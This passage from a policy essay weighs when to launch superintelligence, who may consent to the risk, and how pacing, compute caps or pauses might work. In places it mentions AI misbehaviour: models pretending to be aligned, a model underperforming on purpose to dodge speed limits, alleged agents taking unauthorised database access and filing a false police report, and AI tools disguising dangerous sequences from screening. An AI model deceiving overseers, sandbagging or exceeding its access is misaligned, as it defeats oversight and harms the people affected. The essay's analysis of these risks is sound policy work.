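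Barnett's other objections don't depend on the value of AI successors. He thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years, and that advocates of delay must show that delay would permanently change the far future, not merely postpone an AI-controlled world. This is a strong argument against most claims about the far future, but it is weaker against claims about extinction, one of the few events whose permanence is easy to predict.

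Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes that AI is improving in the same way, and that little supports the idea of models only pretending to be aligned beyond its being logically possible. The history is accurate, but people survived the early plane crashes and could learn from them. The o3 experiment now provides some evidence of pretence, though it falls well short of showing a plot against humanity. If Barnett were right that delay achieves nothing, every formula in this section would give launching at once as the best choice unless the risk were extremely high, so this factual claim probably matters more than his philosophy.

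### Rules for pacing instead of a launch date

Two models from 2026 focus on what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how dangerous the technology is or how fast safety research works, rather than on finding the best date.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator and a single company. The company's technology is either good or bad, and the company cannot undo an expansion of it. People learn which it is both by expanding it and by letting time pass. The company may know more than the regulator, but it takes more risks than society would like because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

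Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may still go slower, perhaps because it has seen a warning sign that the regulator has not, and the regulator has no reason to interfere because that caution also protects society.

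Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because companies have little reason to obey a rule they expect the government to drop. The results still hold if people can make a bad technology safer over time. But the paper gives no figure for how fast AI should go, and it models a single company with no rival.

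In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a rival, but only as a time limit. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 1% and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

Gan uses the 18-month development period from his other models, in which full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus an allowed delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy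 can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

Gan proposes that the company first devote all its computing power to safety, then follow its original development path, starting up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, research that would have taken half of its chips takes an eighth after a year's delay, and the rest can be used to make the system safer. This works if safety research is about 70% as productive as he assumes. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

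Customers would get nothing for the first two years, although the loss sounds small when spread over five. Few AI companies could survive that without outside money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with seven and a half months of learning would let the regulator keep both promises, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable, because without it a regulator has to demand the harsher plan or risk breaking one of its promises.

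## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A calculation can show that launching superintelligence would lengthen the average life, but that does not give anyone permission to launch it. A fund manager who expects a profit still needs a stranger's permission to invest that person's savings, and launching superintelligence would put strangers' lives at risk.

### Surgery without a consent form

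In Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A real heart patient hears the odds, can ask questions, and must consent before the surgeon may operate, however good the odds are. In a 1914 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits an assault. An operation can therefore wrong a patient even if it is in her interest. If the comparison holds, it counts against launching superintelligence without most people's agreement. The developers would also be imposing the risk on eight billion people at once, and would expect to become very rich if the launch succeeded.

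One reply is that nobody chose the status quo either. A ban on superintelligence would bind a woman dying of cancer who would gladly take the risk. If every person could veto launching and could also veto waiting, both would be forbidden, but the world has to do one or the other.

Opponents of haste can argue that when a patient dies waiting for a cure, the cancer kills her, not the people who delayed the cure. A factory that gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure does not harm the patients who die without it. This distinction excuses a company that decides not to build superintelligence. It does less to excuse a government that forbids others to build it, because a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating does harm the patient. Still, if the operation might release a deadly infection into the city, the police may be right to stop it, even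 though the patient loses her only chance. Whether they are right depends mostly on how great the danger is to everyone else.

### The test of compulsory treatment

In Jacobson v. Massachusetts (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that let local boards of health require smallpox vaccination and set a five-dollar fine for refusing. By modern estimates, the vaccine kills about one in a million people who receive it for the first time, while smallpox killed about three in ten who caught it. If it were always wrong to impose a risk of death without each person's consent, this law would have been wrong. Most people accept such laws in an epidemic, so the objection from consent needs a narrower principle.

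The reply about the status quo is no stronger. Suppose a disease will kill 200 of a town's 1,000 people over ten years, and a treatment would kill 100 people immediately but protect everyone else. Some townspeople might choose the treatment for themselves, but few doctors would force it on the whole town, even though doing so would save 100 lives on balance. A treatment with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of protecting everyone would also cause 100 expected deaths, but it could wipe out the whole town.

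Several things made the vaccine easier to justify. Doctors had used it for a century and knew the risk was tiny. An elected legislature had given the power to a public board. People who refused endangered their neighbours, and they were fined rather than vaccinated by force. Superintelligence has almost none of these features. Ord roughly estimates the existential risk from AI at one in ten, which is 100,000 times the vaccine's risk. No legislature has authorised anyone to take that risk, and nobody could pay a fine to avoid it. The point about neighbours partly carries over, because refusing to launch leaves other people exposed to diseases that superintelligence might have cured. But waiting might make superintelligence safer, whereas Cambridge could not have waited ten years for a safer vaccine.

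A launch could therefore be legitimate without everyone's agreement, but the risk would have to be far smaller and better understood, and a public body answerable to the people exposed would have to approve the launch. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population is stricter than any requirement Cambridge had to meet, which seems reasonable because the danger is much greater and extends to every country.

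Bostrom and colleagues, who gave the example of the little girl in Azerbaijan, argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits in proportion to her share of the risk. Their Risk Compensation Principle would have policymakers consider paying people for being exposed to a danger, especially one that could kill them, because they could not be paid afterward if it did. They caution that applying the principle too strictly could discourage useful experiments. Compensation would make the gamble fairer, but people who are paid for a risk they were never asked about have not consented to it.

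### Why people's interests differ

Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety work would cut that risk to 5%. The table shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Person | Chance of living ten more years | If the launch is today | If the launch is in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| 80-year-old | 40% | 80% | 38% |
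| Patient with a year to live | almost none | 80% | almost none |

On these figures, anyone with more than an 84% chance of living another ten years is better off waiting. In rich countries that includes most people under 60, so a vote based on self-interest would probably go against the old and the sick. The poor also have reason to want an earlier date, provided they receive some of the new wealth.

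Bostrom argues that these differences strengthen the case for speed under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. In a group of four of the 20-year-olds and one of the 80-year-olds, waiting raises each young person's chance by 14 percentage points, or 56 in total, and lowers the old person's by 42. If everyone counts equally, they should wait. If the old person's interests count one and a half times as much, her loss counts as 63 and they should launch today.

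He expects giving priority to the poor to have the same effect. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in the years people have left to live but does not close it.

An 80-year-old has already had four times as much life as a 20-year-old, so it is less clear that she is worse off. But Bostrom rejects judging this by the years a person has already lived. He imagines a single dose of a therapy and two people, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without it or live to 50 with it. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare the total length of life each person can expect. By that measure, people of about 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians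 have already lived longer than most people ever will.

This argument works only if "worse off" means worse off without superintelligence. If the launch fails, the 20-year-old dies at 20, after a much shorter life than the 80-year-old's. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the least should therefore worry most about the children a failed launch would kill, which is a reason to wait.

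Bostrom uses the term "full cup" for the view that a life is more or less complete at 70. On this view, the old have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose years that everyone agrees are valuable. Against it, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued their time.

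The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But someone can agree that a year at 85 is valuable and still think that a child has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an old person has to reach 1,000. This milder view also supports delay, and Bostrom's objections barely weaken it.

The people who decide when to launch also have a personal interest in the timing. Bostrom worries that if decision-makers are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, each new group might postpone the launch again. By his argument, the current leaders of AI companies should be patient, because they are rich and mostly healthy. But he also mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons to want an early launch, and these apply to AI company leaders more than to almost anyone else.

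### What the public says about speed

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an Economist poll of 9 to 11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought so, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In a January Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly.

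The age differences are the reverse of what Bostrom's argument about interests would suggest. In YouGov's poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Fear for jobs does not seem to explain this. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, against 73% of those under 30.

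Bostrom notes, however, that what people say they want may not match their interests. Old people may doubt that AI would cure them, or may care more about their grandchildren. The pollsters didn't ask about superintelligence or longer lives, so an 80-year-old may have been thinking of chatbots. The poll result doesn't refute his account of what would benefit old people, but nobody should cite their interests as though they had asked for speed.

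Americans do want the benefits. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. When asked to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, far more than chose any other hope. When asked what should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interest, 47% included legal liability for AI companies in their top three answers, 44% included putting safety before growth and 27% included slowing development. The last figure is much lower than YouGov's 71%, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still prefer three other remedies. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts, the highest.

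People have doubts even about the hope for cures. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that people were split over whether it would improve patients' health.

Anthropic staff expect far more from AI than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary, reports that in August 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Respondents estimated when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not companies would use it. The public could answer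 "don't know", which the analysis excluded, while staff could only skip the question. The public's figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

Staff at AI companies see new models first, and their forecasts of the benefits may well be closer to the truth than the public's. But the difference matters for consent, because a company that relies on its own forecast risks the lives of people who mostly do not share it. Two people who would accept the same risk for a cure could still disagree about launching if only one of them expected the cure to arrive.

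### Whether anyone asked people to weigh the risk

None of these polls asked people what risk they would accept in return for the benefits. Some pollsters did ask for an overall judgement:

- **YouGov, August 2025:** 25% of 1,128 US adults said that "the benefits of AI for society" outweigh the drawbacks, 36% said the reverse, 20% called them about equal and 19% did not know, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
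- **Gallup, 2026:** 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 52% said it does equal amounts of both, according to Gallup (2026).
- **Pew, June 2026:** 3,488 US adults said whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence" in everyday life left them more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both.

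All three questions are about AI in society or daily life, so they cannot show how many people would accept a 5% chance of extinction to cure most diseases ten years sooner. Researchers could ask the public that directly, preferably after giving people time to hear the arguments. Until then, claims that people would accept or refuse the risk are mostly guesses.

Americans are also a small and unusually worried part of the population at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, and in most of them a majority thinks AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, while those in North America and Europe are more sceptical. A slowdown that American voters wanted could therefore disappoint many people elsewhere, though people can approve of today's AI without agreeing to a gamble on superintelligence.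 Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person, so individuals don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents.

### Attempts to give others a say

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the institute also published, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. The institute campaigns for this policy, so the figure should be treated with some caution, though the poll did ask about the technology the statement would prohibit. The statement doesn't define "buy-in", and a majority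 of Americans would be much easier to obtain than a majority of everyone at risk.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The groups claim that the unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

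The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are easier for a court to judge than a forecast of extinction. The plaintiffs may also need them, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. No court had ruled by 13 November. A victory would stop five developers, but it would not decide who could later allow them to resume, and foreign companies could continue.

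Pope Leo XIV has focused on who is responsible. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. His point about institutions fits the vaccination case, where a public board with legal powers made the decision. But human oversight alone would not satisfy the objection from consent, because an AI company head's decision to launch is already a human decision.

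On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office. Disclosure and independent checks would help, because people can't consent to a risk that companies keep to themselves. But the four announced subjects don't cover how much risk a developer may impose or who would approve a launch. The G20's members also don't govern everyone who would bear the risk. They govern most of the world's people, but not those in countries such as Azerbaijan.

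## Ways to pursue the goals at a slower or more selective pace

People who want the benefits of AI without rushing could build narrow systems and defensive technology first, or slow or pause frontier AI development. Each option delays benefits that some people need, and some options could make the world more dangerous.

### Building narrow AI first

Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how useful a narrow system can be. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its forecasts of storm paths were among the most accurate available, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted them.

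An AI model that better predicts a storm's path gives a coastal town more time to evacuate its hospitals. Such a model can't break into computer systems. Its forecasts can be wrong, but forecasters can compare them with those of older models and, within days, with the path the storm took.

Few problems suit narrow AI as well as weather forecasting, which has decades of measurements to learn from and predictions that can soon be checked. Materials science is harder. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which the company thought likely to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In medicine, predictions have to be tested in trials that take years.

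Narrow AI could still do much of what people hope for on climate, and tools to help mediators need only modest improvements. Narrow AI almost certainly couldn't produce growth of 10 to 20% a year, which would require AI to take over nearly every kind of work. Wealth alone justifies little risk under the more cautious assumptions in Jones's model, so rapid growth may be the easiest goal to postpone. Longer life justifies much more risk, and nobody knows whether narrow AI could slow ageing.

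If aging could be greatly slowed without AGI, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without AGI. Launching superintelligence 50 years from now might then be reasonable. People would face five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at roughly a tenth of it, for a total risk equal to about nine and a half years at today's rates.

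Bostrom doubts that such a breakthrough would come quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then take years to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be an increase, because specialised systems could also spread bioweapons or direct swarms of drones. A narrow system is safer than a general one only if its task is safe. For example, AI tools that design proteins have already disguised dangerous genetic sequences so that screening software missed them.

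Building more narrow AI doesn't by itself slow frontier development. If a government pays for ten more programs like AlphaFold while the leading companies carry on as before, patients benefit but the risk from superintelligence stays the same. The risk falls only if the narrow work draws chips and researchers away from frontier development, or makes people more willing to wait for superintelligence.

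### Defences before dangers

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The order in which inventions arrive matters because, for example, a factory that can quickly make a vaccine against any new virus is far more useful if it opens before anyone can easily design viruses.

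This principle can allow superintelligence to come before other dangerous technologies. In his 2014 book, Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology safely, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. An advocate of speed could make the same argument about engineered pandemics. But the argument depends on the superintelligence being aligned, so alignment research should come before both superintelligence and nanotechnology.

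Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar idea in "My techno-optimism" (2023), partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for defence but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted faster progress on cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and software that is hard to hack. He values decentralisation because a government in charge of everyone's defences can use them to control people.

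In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin also suggested preparing for the possibility that the defences wouldn't be ready in time, with a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies renewed permission every week.

Prioritising defensive technology has few obvious drawbacks as a policy, but its benefits are easy to overestimate. A program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, so whether it serves defence or attack often depends on who gets early access. Much of the work also lacks paying customers. Few landlords will install better air filters against a pandemic that may never come, whereas companies pay well for stronger general models. Without public money or legal requirements, the dangerous technology will probably still arrive before the defences.

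### How Amodei's pacing would work

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. People would keep the AI they have but wait somewhat longer for cures that need stronger systems.

The embedded evaluators in his first step would have ongoing access to a company, much like employees. They would check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, looking at the training process as well as the finished model. An auditor who sees only the finished model may find that it behaves well in every test, but someone inside could also learn what the grader had rewarded and whether managers had dismissed a warning. METR's staff had six days at OpenAI to investigate after the July attack, whereas embedded evaluators might have noticed the trouble beforehand.

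As Amodei describes them, the evaluators would have no power to stop a training run, so their reports would make AI safer only if managers, regulators or the public acted on them. A law would therefore have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they may publish without the company's consent, and what happens if the company refuses to show them something. The White House accord leaves these points open.

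On 30 November 2026 Amodei published what he called an early outline of AI legislation, based on five principles:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

Assessments, audits and evaluators would show how dangerous the systems are. The other two principles would restrict how fast companies move, and the speed limits are aimed at self-improving AI. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to Amodei, has taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

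A speed limit on AI progress would need a way to measure that progress, and there is no agreed measure. Regulators could count the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but misses improvements in algorithms. They could limit how fast capability scores may rise, though a company learns the score only after it has built the model, and a model might underperform on purpose. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would address recursive self-improvement most directly, but it is the hardest option. A simple rule would bar a company from training a successor until evaluators have finished investigating the current model. That would tie the pace of development to the speed of oversight, but it would also give companies a reason to demand short investigations.

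There may be little time to choose. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if there is no slowdown. Jurkovic concludes that in many cases where alignment remains unsolved, avoiding catastrophe would require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. He therefore wants outside groups to start now on measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and the use of computing power. For the same reason, he would rather persuade companies directly or lobby California than wait for Congress. He would turn to Washington mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

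### Moving chips from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the pace of AI development by capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, which would force them to move chips to other uses. The companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The table shows one of the paper's examples, with rounded figures.

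| Use of the company's computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, customers get more than two and a half times as much computing power as before. The proposal could therefore spread the benefits of existing AI faster while delaying benefits that need stronger systems. It would serve medicine and education better than a general halt, if there is enough demand for the extra computing power.

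Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company's computing power doubles every six months and the cap cuts the share used for capabilities research from 64% to 15%, the total has to grow 4.3-fold to restore the original amount of research computing. That takes about 12.6 months. Research computing then grows as fast as it would have without the cap, but about a year behind. To keep slowing progress, the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

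Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. A company could also evade the cap by describing capability research as product development or safety work, and auditors would need to understand the work to notice. Better algorithms could weaken the cap by letting the remaining researchers do more with fewer chips.

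The AI Futures Project thinks it may be good for the United States to start slowing AI development alone, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

Supporters of pacing disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and thinks an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risks very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

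Others oppose pacing altogether, including Kumar in the TIME opinion piece *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). The case against pacing is strongest if extra time does nothing for safety. If extra time does help, the medical calculation implies that the year in Larsen and Dean's estimate is worth the lives lost by waiting, as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

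### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them.

| Kind of pause | How long it could last | Its main advantage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead on safety | Until a competitor catches up, so a few months at present | Needs no new regulator and ends by itself | The lead is too short to be useful |
| A government imposes a moratorium | As long as the government keeps it | Doesn't depend on one company's lead | Work moves abroad or to the military, or the ban outlasts its purpose |
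| Countries agree on a prohibition | Indefinitely | Can cover military projects too | Some countries cheat, or enforcement becomes oppressive |

A government could instead permit AGI once its developer met certain safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could write sensible standards precisely enough. He also thinks a smaller agreement is possible if American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle.

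He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. The most serious are those that would leave more dangerous people in charge. A ban could drive AI work underground or to less scrupulous developers. A ban that exempted national security could move the work from companies to armed forces, which would have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. The surveillance needed to enforce a ban could also push the world towards totalitarian rule. A pause that only wasted time would be bad for the sick, but the world could recover from it.

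Bostrom also worries that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, nobody will listen the next time. The aftermath of the 2023 open letter suggests this fear is exaggerated. AI companies ignored the letter and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later more than a thousand of their employees asked for the means to slow down. Bostrom allows that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

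The sharpest disagreement is over whether and when a leading developer should pause. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but offers a plan in case that can't be achieved. The companies most concerned about alignment would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would wait until the last possible moment, when they could use nearly superintelligent systems for alignment research. He rejects the view that these companies must stop now whatever their rivals do, because stopping now would lose them the lead they might need later.

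In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company can pause conditionally. It would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its example didn't persuade others. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

If a company with a six-month lead tries this for two months and nobody follows, it still has four months to use at the end and has learned something about its rivals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely rivals are to follow and how much more useful the two months would have been if saved for the end. The company would also have to decide when it had waited long enough. Irving himself notes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, although he makes this point to dispute the idea that a conditional agreement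 is easy to get.

### Why an agreement becomes harder to enforce

Carlsmith thinks safe AI development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and *capability restraint*, his term for the ability to steer and hold back development. He argues that anyone who admits there are realistic cases in which humanity must slow down to survive, but opposes slowing down, is in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for being able to slow down, but a weaker one for any particular restriction, because a bad restriction might not save anybody.

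Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take another step once it is safe enough. A treaty that only stops progress is easier to design, because one that also allows progress needs an institution to evaluate new systems. The treaty's members might have to share their algorithms and other secrets with that institution, and few governments would want a rival to see them. The arrangement would also concentrate AI development in fewer hands, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. He also fears that badly planned restraint would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

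Chips give inspectors a good starting point, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of them from a very specific supply chain. But the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, which makes inspection harder. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months.

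Suppose a treaty bans a certain kind of system, and a hidden project has 1% of the computing power needed to build it. The computing power needed would have to halve about 6.6 times before the project's chips were enough.

| How quickly the requirement halves | Time until the hidden chips are enough |
|---|---|
| Every 4 months | 2.2 years |
| Every 8 months | 4.4 years |
| Every 32 months | 17.7 years |

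If better inspections limited the hidden project to 0.1% instead of 1%, the treaty would last only about 2.2 years longer at the eight-month rate. Slowing research on algorithms to a quarter of its speed would add more than 13 years, but such research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. The calculation leaves out increases in the number and performance of hidden chips, which would shorten all these times. In the worst case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, which makes any restrictions impossible to enforce.

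These times also assume that the hidden project gets the best algorithms. Keeping research secret would slow such a project, but would also make it harder for rivals to jointly approve further progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead describes a scenario in which all AI research becomes public, an international effort delays superintelligence until 2040, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. This would reduce the concentration of power, but cheats could use every published improvement, so the agreement would depend more on finding their chips. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which suggests that the great powers would rely on threats to one another's data centres as well as on inspectors.

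### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that a pause now would mean never building superintelligence, which the essay treats as worse than a moderate existential risk. wolajacy argues that only two forces drive AI forward: steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. Only the slow improvement of chips would remain.

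Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares people with this worry to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

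There are historical examples on both sides. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (genes combined from different organisms), and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The US government stopped the commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel in the 1970s. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but four decades later the country still had no commercial reprocessing plant. Demand probably explains the difference, since genetic engineering soon became valuable while reprocessing remained expensive. AI already has many paying customers, which supports Grace's view. A funding collapse could still slow the restart without preventing it.

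Waiting 80 years to restart AI development would be a small loss for humanity's long-term future. But almost every adult alive today would be dead by then, so for them the pause might as well be permanent.

Bostrom worries more than Grace does that a pause could become permanent, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. He compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. People dread an immediate shock out of proportion to a later one, so whenever the date comes they may decide "not today". He expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad control over timing, because nobody else could go ahead if it kept delaying. The agreements that would allow the longest pauses are therefore also the most likely to make a pause permanent.

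Someone who cares mainly about humanity eventually getting safe superintelligence can weigh the danger of a pause becoming permanent against the gain in safety. If a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, it is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If it would cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, that chance has to be below about 1%.

A fixed end date would make a pause less likely to become permanent, but it would let companies stockpile chips. If the pause instead lasted until a safety milestone was met, the milestone might prove unreachable, or the people in charge might keep moving it. Another option is for a government to let the pause expire unless legislators voted to renew it, and to limit chip purchases in the meantime. Supporters of a longer pause would then have to make their case again at every vote.
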